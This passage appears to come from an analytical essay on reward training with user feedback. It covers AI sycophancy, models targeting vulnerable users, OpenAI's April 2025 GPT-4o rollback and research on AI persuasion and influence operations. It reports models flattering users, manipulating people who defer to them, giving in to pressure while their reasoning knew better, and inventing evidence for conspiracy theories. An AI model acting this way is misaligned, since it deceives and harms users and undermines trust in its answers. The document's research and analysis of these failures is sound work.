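This is a good defence of the findings that matter most here. The researchers assumed that some users reward harmful replies, but not that the model would sort people into groups or that the filters and tests would fail. However, the defence doesn't show how common the problem is. A simulated gameable user reliably rewards encouragement, whereas a real one might give a thumbs-up and later regret it, or never rate anything.

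The outside evidence cited in the paper is also weaker than it looked in 2024. The paper cites Wen and colleagues' experiment with human judges as evidence that real people can be fooled in this way, but the faults in the experiment's code have since weakened that support. It also notes that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm came from some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. That fits the paper's findings, but companion apps may simply attract more vulnerable people.

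### Ratings from real users

Williams and colleagues ruled out testing this directly, partly on the ethical grounds that it would mean training a model to exploit real people in distress. Later studies with real users cover parts of the question.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a Llama model partly on the heart reactions that people left in Meta's chatbot. Users gave hearts to about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the hearts, then combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them. The biggest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

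That version's helpfulness score fell by 16%, and its safety score fell too. The heart predictor sometimes gave lower scores to proper refusals, since people rarely like being refused. The model also began saying goodbye too early, because users often leave a heart at the end of a chat. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. Training on real reactions can evidently teach a model behavior that nobody planned. But we can't tell from the averages that Han and colleagues report whether the model treated vulnerable people differently.

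Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied users' ratings in *Who's in Charge?* but did not train a model on them. The team, which included researchers at Anthropic, used an automated system to search conversations with Claude for signs that the model might distort someone's beliefs, make their value judgements for them, or script important personal decisions. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than usual.

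Ratings were also above average when users seemed to have actually adopted a false belief. They were well below average when users had acted on the model's words in ways that didn't reflect their own values, and many of those users said they regretted it. Users can give a model low ratings for harm they notice, but they often don't notice that they have been misled.

Severe vulnerability appeared in about 0.3% of conversations, well under the 2% in the simulation. The two figures measure different things, since a person in crisis won't necessarily reward bad advice.

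Sharma and colleagues also tested a standard reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts. The share of disempowering answers changed little. So raw thumbs-ups seem to create a worse incentive than a reward model built with other aims, though that reward model didn't remove the problem either. OpenAI used thumbs-up data more directly in its ChatGPT update of April 2025.

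### How specific foresight has to be

Williams and colleagues foresaw manipulation. They write that they chose settings where they expected it, and Carroll said in his talk that they had "an intuition that this would lead to higher manipulation". But they underestimated how hard it would be to remove or detect. They had expected the filter to work almost everywhere, and they were surprised that the public tests detected so little.

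If a developer has read the paper but still trains a chatbot on users' thumbs-up ratings, and the chatbot starts encouraging gamblers to gamble, which parts of that result could the developer honestly call unforeseen?

A reasonable standard is that someone foresees a harm specifically enough when they know what precaution to take. They don't need to foresee every detail. A landlord who leaves a staircase unlit doesn't know which tenant will fall, or on which step, but he knows enough to replace the bulb. A vague sense that something might go wrong is too little, because then every harm would count as foreseen.

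By that standard, the kind of harm is now foreseeable. The paper describes chatbots that endorse harmful habits and hide failures from customers, and a developer can look for both. The exact tactic may still be new. The goodbyes could arise without anyone at Meta predicting them, and nobody could have guessed the remark about subtitles. But a developer who installs a filter now knows to check what the model does instead.

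*Targeting* is foreseeable too, even if the cue is not. Whatever the cue, the developer can check whether the people who reward harmful answers get worse advice than everyone else, without having to guess that the model will target people who like red. Other researchers have given similar warnings. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for tailoring models to individuals, but lists manipulation fitted to a user's emotional vulnerabilities among the risks. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), on chatbots used for mental health support, calls users' attachment to such systems "a predictable consequence" of how companies optimise them, and adds that companies may describe the results as edge cases.

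A practical way to check for targeting now exists as well. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested 15 models as customer-service assistants. They wrote customers' messages in pairs that differed by one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now." They then gave the assistant a hidden sales goal and counted how often it used the customer's situation as a reason to accept the offer. Their measure is

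targeting = rise in exploitation of vulnerable customers − rise in exploitation of matched customers

where each rise compares the assistant with and without the goal. With the goal stated plainly in the assistant's instructions, the nine open models scored 10.4 percentage points for money trouble and 6.7 for distress. For customers who said they knew little about the subject, the score was −3.4, so models don't exploit every weakness. A developer could make the same comparison before and after training on thumbs-ups. The matched pairs would catch only weaknesses that somebody had thought to test, however, and an arbitrary cue such as a favourite colour would escape them.

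A developer has the best excuse for not foreseeing the size of the harm. Nobody has measured how many real users would be affected, and a company that balances thumbs-ups against other rewards, as Meta did, is training quite differently from Williams and colleagues. Size also affects the verdict, since recklessness and double effect both depend partly on how the risk compares with the benefit. But the excuse no longer holds once a chatbot has been running for months, because the company then has the conversations and ratings and can look for the pattern, as Sharma and colleagues did.

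### Targeting that nobody planned

In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, a human gave an airline's assistant the goal of promoting a $150 voucher over a $420 refund. The assistant advised a customer to take the voucher *because* money was tight. The instruction didn't mention hardship, so the model came up with that tactic itself. In Williams and colleagues' therapy setting, nobody set a sales goal, but the training favoured replies that earned thumbs-ups.

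Some of the conversations can be described as sycophancy rather than manipulation, since many of the simulated therapy users already wanted to drink or gamble and the model may only be agreeing with them. Sycophancy is a poor description of Pedro's conversation, because he asks what he should do and his dependence on the model makes its answer effective. The model answers him with complete certainty when it has a note that he will defer to it.

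El-Sayed and colleagues' definition covers this case because it doesn't require intent, while Susser's might not cover it. But Franklin and colleagues kept intent mainly to rule out accidents, and this pattern is systematic, because the same model gives opposite advice to two people whose circumstances differ only in how easily they can be led. Researchers can also study the tactics without finding a plan behind them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from how well they work on people.

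In the favourite-colour test, the colour only determines who gets the harmful reply. The reply still works through the user's wish for approval, even though a model that selects users by colour may have no notion of weakness. A fraudster's mailing list can work the same way if the person who compiled it recorded who had answered earlier letters without asking why.

So "manipulation" seems the right word, as long as "targeting" isn't taken to mean that a person chose the targets. The developer's role depends on what it does after someone finds the pattern. If the company keeps the model because of its ratings, it is relying on the targeting, much like the chatbot company that drops its filter to regain approval.

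## The ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of the model behind ChatGPT that it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model was so flattering that OpenAI withdrew it within days. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Because the update reached real users and OpenAI has publicly explained its actions twice, the case shows what "unintended" can mean for a commercial product.

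### From the new reward to the rollback

The update was to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that OpenAI trains each update on several reward signals. They cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour), and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

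Adding a signal also changes how much the others count. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main reward gives a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while user feedback gives them 0.3 and 0.9. If user feedback makes up 20% of the total, the frank answer scores 0.86 and the flattering one 0.66. At 50%, the frank answer scores 0.65 and the flattering one 0.75. The flattering answer scores higher once user feedback exceeds 40% of the total, so developers can end up rewarding flattery without deciding to.

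OpenAI did not say how it weighted the reward signals, but its early assessment was that something like this had happened. The update also changed the chatbot's memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that engineers made many candidate versions of the update and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. OpenAI then ran A/B tests, giving different versions to different groups of users and comparing the results. Users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

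Some staff who chatted with the new version reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway, "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April, and users began complaining immediately. One asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it "has potential". Other replies were more worrying. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

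Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on "short-term feedback" and that desirable qualities such as being supportive "can have unintended side effects". It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That might catch some advice that users come to regret, but long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval. Later ratings can reward a model for changing the person who gives them, as they did with the simulated users who tried something harmful and enjoyed it.

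### Where the accounts differ

OpenAI and the New York Times agree on most of the events but differ on how clearly anyone had identified the problem before the launch. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, because some testers were more concerned about tone and style. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH went too far in keeping conversations going and validating users with over-the-top language. Three employees told the reporters that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

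Both accounts could be literally true, because a discussion among colleagues isn't a formal test result and OpenAI acknowledges that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". In their story, Hill and Valentino-DeVries place the Slack channel before the launch decision, but they don't give its date or say whether the people who approved the launch had read it.

How serious the fault was depends on what the decision-makers knew. If they heard only that the model felt off, they may never have considered sycophancy, though they should have, which points towards negligence under the *Model Penal Code*. If they knew what the team was discussing, they took the risk consciously, which is closer to recklessness.

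The accounts also describe the A/B results differently. OpenAI says it measures "usage patterns" in these tests, but only Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that HH brought people back more often.

Training on users' preferences also predated April 2025, although OpenAI's description of an "additional reward signal" might suggest it was new. The Wall Street Journal report *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025; republished by Low, 2025, as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*) describes a method called "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and engineers trained GPT-4o on which ones users preferred.

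Early versions trained heavily in this way improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning but did far better than expected on LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Engineers kept using the method for later updates, even though some staff had warned that relying on it too much could make the model unsafe.

### What people already knew about sycophancy

Hill and Valentino-DeVries trace the warning about "sycophant models" that "single-mindedly pursue human approval" to a researcher in 2021. Anthropic developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) still uses three of the evaluation's question sets, which check whether a model's answers match opinions the user has just expressed.

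In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, also at Anthropic, published the study of raters' preferences that Shapira and colleagues later drew on. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that only volcanic activity forms mountains. According to Georgetown Law's summary, models trained on human preferences sometimes preferred a convincingly written answer that endorsed the misconception to a correct answer. Sharma and colleagues also created tests of whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user questions it, and whether it judges a piece of work differently when the user claims to have written it.

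In its Model Spec, OpenAI included the instruction "don't be sycophantic" and asked the model to behave like "a firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise". OpenAI would hardly have published this rule if it had wanted flattery. But the rule also shows that OpenAI had thought of the danger, so it can't plausibly say that sycophancy was unforeseeable.

Even so, OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its launch process. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, along with some high-stakes subjects such as suicide. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance and models that mirror their users, but had not made this research part of the launch process.

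An off-the-shelf test might have missed the problem anyway. Five months earlier, Williams and colleagues had reported that models trained on simulated users' ratings could become harmful while their scores on public sycophancy tests barely changed. But HH was much less subtle than those models. Ordinary users noticed the flattery almost at once, so a tester looking for it would probably have found it.

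### What Krueger said was foreseen

Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Having a Mental Health Crisis*, she had left the company in spring 2024, a year before HH existed, so her remark is not a verdict on the April update.

Her remark ends a passage about Replika, an app for creating chatbot friends, which ran on OpenAI's technology in 2020. Many users fell in love with their chatbots. When the app began charging for erotic messages, some wrote that they needed their Replikas to manage depression or suicidal tendencies. Krueger tested OpenAI's model on questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She and some colleagues thought it risky to let Replika use the technology,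 while others argued that adults should be free to do as they liked. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together.

Just before the words about foresight, Krueger said that "training chatbots to engage with people and keep them coming back presented risks". She therefore meant harm to people who use chatbots designed to hold their attention, and she had learned from the Replika case how vulnerable some of those people were. This risk is specific enough to suggest a precaution, such as checking how a new version treats people in distress before counting its return rate as a success.

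But she did not say that anyone had predicted the flattery in HH or that thumbs-up ratings would cause it. The people who approved HH also may not have known about a debate among colleagues four or five years earlier.

### Return rates, flattery and harm

OpenAI almost certainly intended the update to raise return rates, but it may not have intended the other effects. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in early 2023 the company began tracking how often people used the chatbot, and that some colleagues wondered at the time why it would matter. By April 2025 the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure. Schechner and colleagues report that staff could follow GPT-4o's contribution to daily user numbers on internal dashboards and heard about it in company meetings. By Bratman's test, people who intend an effect track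 it in this way.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a more modest explanation from OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, who said the company treats returning users as a sign that people find ChatGPT useful. Ward and colleagues' test would distinguish this motive from wanting users to return as an end in itself, as it did for thumbs-ups.

OpenAI probably had both motives. In October 2025, Turley sent staff a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year, so the company was trying to increase use as well as measure it. Businesses ordinarily want customers to come back.

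OpenAI did not aim at flattery for its own sake. If HH had been just as popular without the flattery, nobody at the company would have had a reason to choose a different version, and the team that complained about its tone would have been pleased. It is harder to settle whether OpenAI intended flattery as a means to popularity.

The clearest case of *foreseen* flattery was the rollback. OpenAI replaced HH with GG, a version from late March. GG was also one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote had made the chatbot "too sycophant-y and annoying". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. The flattery didn't improve the model's maths, so it was a side effect, but one that OpenAI now knew about and accepted.

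Under the doctrine of double effect, such a choice can be permissible if the benefit is large enough and the company tries to reduce the harm. OpenAI did adjust the system prompt of the version it kept. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) acknowledges that adjusting the system prompt has a more limited effect than changing the training.

Harm to vulnerable users served none of OpenAI's aims, so the only question is how far the company foresaw it. In March, Altman and other leaders had received puzzling emails from people who believed ChatGPT was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had also run a month-long study of 981 people, in which those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. If heavy use caused even part of this, a version that brought people back more often would tend to make it worse.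 But the pattern may also exist because people in trouble use chatbots more.

OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. In May 2025 it wrote that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much a year before. That may be true of ChatGPT, but OpenAI's staff had already seen people use Replika this way. The harm was therefore foreseeable, and some employees had foreseen harm of this kind. Whether the company foresaw it depends on whose knowledge counts as the company's.

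HH can explain only a small part of the harm, because it was in use for only a few days. The strange emails arrived before its release, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe people losing touch with reality throughout the spring and summer, when GG was again the default. According to Fortune (2025), the complaint in one of the lawsuits that followed calls the decision to curtail safety testing "intentional", but calls a death only the "foreseeable consequence" of that decision.

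### Whether flattery was a means

Flattery was arguably a means, given how OpenAI chose HH. OpenAI compared finished versions and released the one that users preferred and returned to. After the launch, its teams found that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked, and users evidently liked flattery. If flattery improved HH's results in the comparison, and OpenAI chose HH because of those results, then OpenAI got what it wanted partly through flattery. Its testers had noticed the excessive validation, so it could have guessed that flattery explained some of HH's popularity.

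The opposing argument is that something can contribute to a success without being anyone's means to it. In Kamm's example, bombers go ahead *because* grieving civilians won't rebuild a destroyed facility, but she denies that they bomb *in order to* cause the grief. OpenAI's managers could similarly have taken high return rates as evidence of a better model, since an A/B test shows which version people return to but not why.

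It therefore matters how much of HH's lead came from flattery. Suppose HH raised daily returns by 3 percentage points, 2 through better answers and 1 through flattery, while an honest rival raised them by 2.5 through better answers alone. HH then wins only because it flatters. Ward and colleagues test for intent by supposing that the rival was certain to get the extra point too. The rival would then have 3.5 points and beat HH, so a company that knew these figures and still chose HH would have intended the returns that flattery produced.

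Now suppose HH's better answers were worth 3 points. HH would beat the rival by 4 to 2.5, and would still win by 4 to 3.5 if the rival got the extra point. In that case, the flattery would have come with a version that could win on its better answers alone.

There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI had such a breakdown, and Ward and colleagues' test depends on what the chooser believed. The outside evidence is mixed. The early versions of GPT-4o that people loved on LM Arena were hardly better at science or reasoning, which suggests that much of their appeal came from their manner. One person who worked on the model told Schechner and colleagues that training on user signals had given engagement a "'wow' bump".

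Naveed and Fain found little benefit from extra flattery. They tested GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, with four sets of instructions. One left it at its default, one told it to put accuracy before agreement, and two told it to be agreeable, either mildly or strongly. They randomly assigned 200 people to discuss policy questions with one of these assistants, and another 198 to get feedback from one on emails they had written. Participants' ratings of the two agreeable assistants were not higher than the default's by a statistically significant margin for respect, trustworthiness or satisfaction. But the default was already quite sycophantic, each group had only about 50 people, and the ratings didn't measure whether people would have come back the next day.

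OpenAI withdrew HH once the flattery became obvious, as its defenders can point out. In this it resembles the chatbot company that keeps its filter and accepts a lower approval rate. But HH's most vocal users already hated it and were publicly mocking it, so OpenAI may have lost little approval by withdrawing it.

The GPT-5 release is more informative, because this time reducing sycophancy did lose the company approval. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 after training it to be less sycophantic, and many users complained that it was cold. Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In October, Turley told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and in December Altman asked for "better use of user signals" to put OpenAI at the top of rankings such as LM Arena. But OpenAI did not withdraw GPT-5, and letting adults choose a warmer model is different from wanting to flatter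 them. A spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the company balances user feedback against expert review and extensive testing.

On balance, OpenAI seems to have treated approval and return rates as means to an end, and flattery as a risk it accepted without looking closely. That defence is weaker for later versions. If a company knows that flattery can raise its return rate and still chooses versions by return rate, it needs to measure flattery separately and reject any version that leads because of it. Otherwise, the company is relying on flattery whenever flattery determines which version it chooses.

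### What changed, and how models score in 2026

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. Stanford researcher Sanmi Koyejo told Fortune at the time that fully addressing sycophancy would require changes to how developers train models.

OpenAI made such a change with GPT-5. It scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training, much as Wei and colleagues penalised misconduct in their prosecutor models. OpenAI reports that the score on a fixed set of conversations fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. The second result is more convincing, because a model trained on a score may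 learn to get better scores without becoming less sycophantic, but both results depend on OpenAI's own way of detecting sycophancy.

OpenAI later added mental health and emotional reliance to its pre-release safety tests, as it explained when it introduced GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that the model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age. Anthropic describes sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over its predecessor, with a slight increase in "wet blanket" answers that are too discouraging or moralising.

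Outside researchers still find a good deal of sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the users described deception or illegal behaviour. Naveed and Fain found that GPT-5.4-mini agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time by default on one of the 2022 question sets, against 54.8% when instructed to prioritise accuracy. When a simulated user repeatedly challenged its answers to factual questions, its accuracy was 59.6% by default and 81.9% with that instruction.

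In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how long models resist a user who keeps arguing for a mistaken belief. A language model played the user and produced a new argument after each reply, for up to 25 turns. The researchers counted a collapse when the tested model asserted the mistaken belief as its own view. They used 100 questions that assumed a factual error and 100 that assumed a stereotype.

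| Model | False facts: collapse within 5 turns | Within 25 turns | Stereotypes: collapse within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The figures for false facts include the 2% to 8% of questions that the model didn't answer correctly even at the start. Claude Sonnet 5 was both a tested model and the judge, so its own results are less certain, though a human checker agreed with 88% of its verdicts on a sample of 100 turns. Few real users would argue for 25 turns. A model can also give in under pressure without being prone to flattery, so these results can't show whether OpenAI's training against sycophancy has lasted.

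Tang and colleagues analysed cases where models gave in to users. Where they could read a model's written reasoning, it still contained the correct position in 50–89% of these cases. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, correctly explained that traffic lights detect the metal in cars, while the user insisted that they weigh the cars. On the twelfth turn, it agreed with the user. In its reasoning, it had identified agreeing as a lie and planned to add a correction, but it left the correction out of its reply. Written reasoning is imperfect evidence, but this looks more like trying to please the user than being persuaded.

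Naveed and Fain's participants rated the accuracy-first assistant, which best resisted pressure to give wrong answers, as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the default. Their emails were about equally good whichever assistant they used. Participants may have disliked its manner more than its accuracy, since it was also instructed to point out problems in their reasoning. Either way, a company that chose among the four by user ratings would have rejected it.

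## Influence operations and how much persuasive skill adds to them

A flattering chatbot affects the person using it. In an influence operation, that person is the operator, and the public sees only the posts. Even if training on human approval produces a skill that carries over to propaganda, it helps operators only if weak arguments had been limiting their influence.

### What operators ask models to do

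Most of the public record comes from the companies whose models the operators used. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described ten cases of misuse, including comment spamming apparently from the Philippines and covert influence attempts possibly linked to Russia and Iran. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covered four covert influence cases and noted that people who misuse AI typically combine it with older tools such as websites and social media accounts.

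Much of the work in influence operations is clerical. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that the company had banned. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), one group of operators posed as Americans and Chinese immigrants and encouraged an influencer to criticise the United States. The operators also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. They used it to extract usernames, format worksheets and polish their work reports.

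Some operations try to silence people instead of persuading them. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, which it refused to do. The same user also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations. The tactics included running thousands of fake accounts to report dissidents' accounts, according to MLex's *OpenAI says it disrupted AI use in Chinese operation against Japanese PM* (2026), and better arguments would have added nothing to this mass reporting.

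Claude had more responsibility in an influence-as-a-service operation that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. *Anthropic Details Misuse of Claude AI in Influence and Fraud Campaigns* explains that Claude wrote for more than 100 automated accounts and also made tactical decisions for them. Candid.Technology reported that the operation tracked each persona's traits and past engagement, and had the accounts reply with humour or sarcasm when accused of being bots. The operation served at least four campaigns, and its methods resembled a state's, but nobody has confirmed a sponsor. Claude mainly saved labour, since keeping that many personas in character would otherwise take a sizeable staff.

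These cases aren't a fair sample. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says it presents the most notable and novel activity the company has found, not typical misuse. Developers also can't see operators who run open models on their own computers. The reports show what operators do with models, but undetected operations may be better than the reported ones, and some may have succeeded.

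### An institute with borrowed experts

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes one operation in unusual detail. Its operators very likely worked from Russia and used VPNs to get around OpenAI's block on the country. They promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with an address in Israel. On its website, the institute claimed Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama among its experts and ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia.

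The operators wrote their prompts in Russian. ChatGPT produced posts, mostly in English, that advertised the institute's articles, and replies to real users of the newsletter platform Substack, usually asking them to follow the institute. The operators told it to hide any linguistic clue that they were Russian. One operator also had it write German posts for Lahme Ente ("lame duck"), a channel on the messaging app Telegram that routinely attacked Ukraine, the EU and the German government. Another had it design logos for a dozen Telegram channels and summarise their activity in Russian.

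ChatGPT did not write the website's articles. When OpenAI checked a sample of 36, it found that the institute had copied 34 from elsewhere on the internet and credited some to the wrong author. An article on migration, for example, appeared under the name of an Australian professor of food science.

Typical posts got few views, and the institute's official accounts had few subscribers. The Telegram channels had more, with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of Category Three on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories and rates operations by their spread across platforms and their reach among real audiences. Neither the scale nor the follower counts measure whether anyone changed their mind.

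The operation relied mainly on borrowed authority. Readers were supposed to trust the institute because of its experts, and the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write fluent English that would bring readers to the website. Fluency was useful to them. One article on the site called a German government "the Svetofor coalition", using the word for a traffic light in Russian and several other Slavic languages, which points to machine translation. A current language model would be unlikely to make that mistake. But an older and much less persuasive model could have done most of what the operators asked of ChatGPT. The main exception is the posts for Lahme Ente, which argued for a position and whose effect has not been measured.

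### Models against champion debaters

Current models are very persuasive, though operators may make little use of that skill. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), several of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, British participants discussed one of ten policy questions in writing with either a person or a leading AI model, without being told which. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, were paid to prepare for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

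| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | 12.9 |

The shifts are relative to a control group that chatted with a model about something non-political. For the coaching, 43 of the debaters returned to practise against the AI that had beaten them, and could see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They made more factual claims afterwards, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

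The models' advantage seems to come from speed. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the models write messages about as short and as slow as the debaters', the models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and their checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the different groups of persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion, and the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Participants were hardly any more likely to suspect their partner of making things up when more claims were false.

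The models' lead disappears when they have to write like a person, so it seems to come more from recalling many facts quickly than from a talent for manipulation learned from raters. That recall comes largely from the first stage of training. The experiments didn't compare training methods, though, and RLHF may help a model turn what it knows into a readable case. A reply on social media has no room for 37 claims, so a propagandist who posts short comments gives up much of the models' advantage.

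When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the models' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In their 2025 study of 19 models, 36–42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month.

Models can change people's behaviour as well as their survey answers. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to Claude raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a professional canvasser. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizeable effects on political behaviour.

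### Arguing for conspiracy theories

Policy questions have reasonable arguments on both sides, but an influence operation may want people to believe something false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each then discussed it with a model instructed to argue for or against it. Standard GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points out of 100 when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when arguing against it. A version without safeguards had about the same effects, so the standard safeguards did little to stop the model from persuading people of conspiracy theories.

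One participant put the chance that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour at 49%. After GPT-4o argued for the idea with invented evidence, the participant's estimate rose to 99%. In a second conversation the model corrected its false claims, and the estimate fell to 10%. Corrections generally left people believing the theory less than they had at the start, but real influence operations don't send their audience corrections.

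In another experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It lowered belief about as much as before, but raised it by only 4.6 points instead of 11.9. Part of the drop came from the 15% of conversations in which the model didn't try to promote the theory, often because it started presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Even when it did promote the theory, it was only 64% as effective as before. It could still mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context, and a fact-checker who looked at each claim separately would have found little to correct.

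The last experiment used four newer models, with permission to invent evidence.

| Model | Conversations in which it tried to promote the theory | False claims when told to promote it | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 usually ignored the instruction and argued against the theory. This restraint matters more for misuse than the accuracy instruction does, because an operator writes the model's instructions and is unlikely to ask for accuracy, so the developer has to build the restraint into the model. GPT-5.2 shows that this is possible in a capable model, though companies released the other three capable models without it.

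The experiments have two limits as evidence about propaganda. Participants chose theories they were already unsure about, so the results don't show whether a model could win over a firm sceptic. Participants also seemed reluctant to spread their new beliefs. After a model had argued for a theory, the share who said they would post in its favour rose by at most 9 points, and the rise wasn't statistically significant for any of the four models. Arguing against a theory cut that share by 24 points. An operation that depends on ordinary people to spread its message would therefore find it easier to change their beliefs than to get them to repeat the message.

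### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

All of these participants had agreed to discuss a subject with the persuader. Kalla (2026) tested persuasion without such an agreement in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, a field experiment with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot. A third group also used an unmodified chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

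Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a question with two possible answers. A single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

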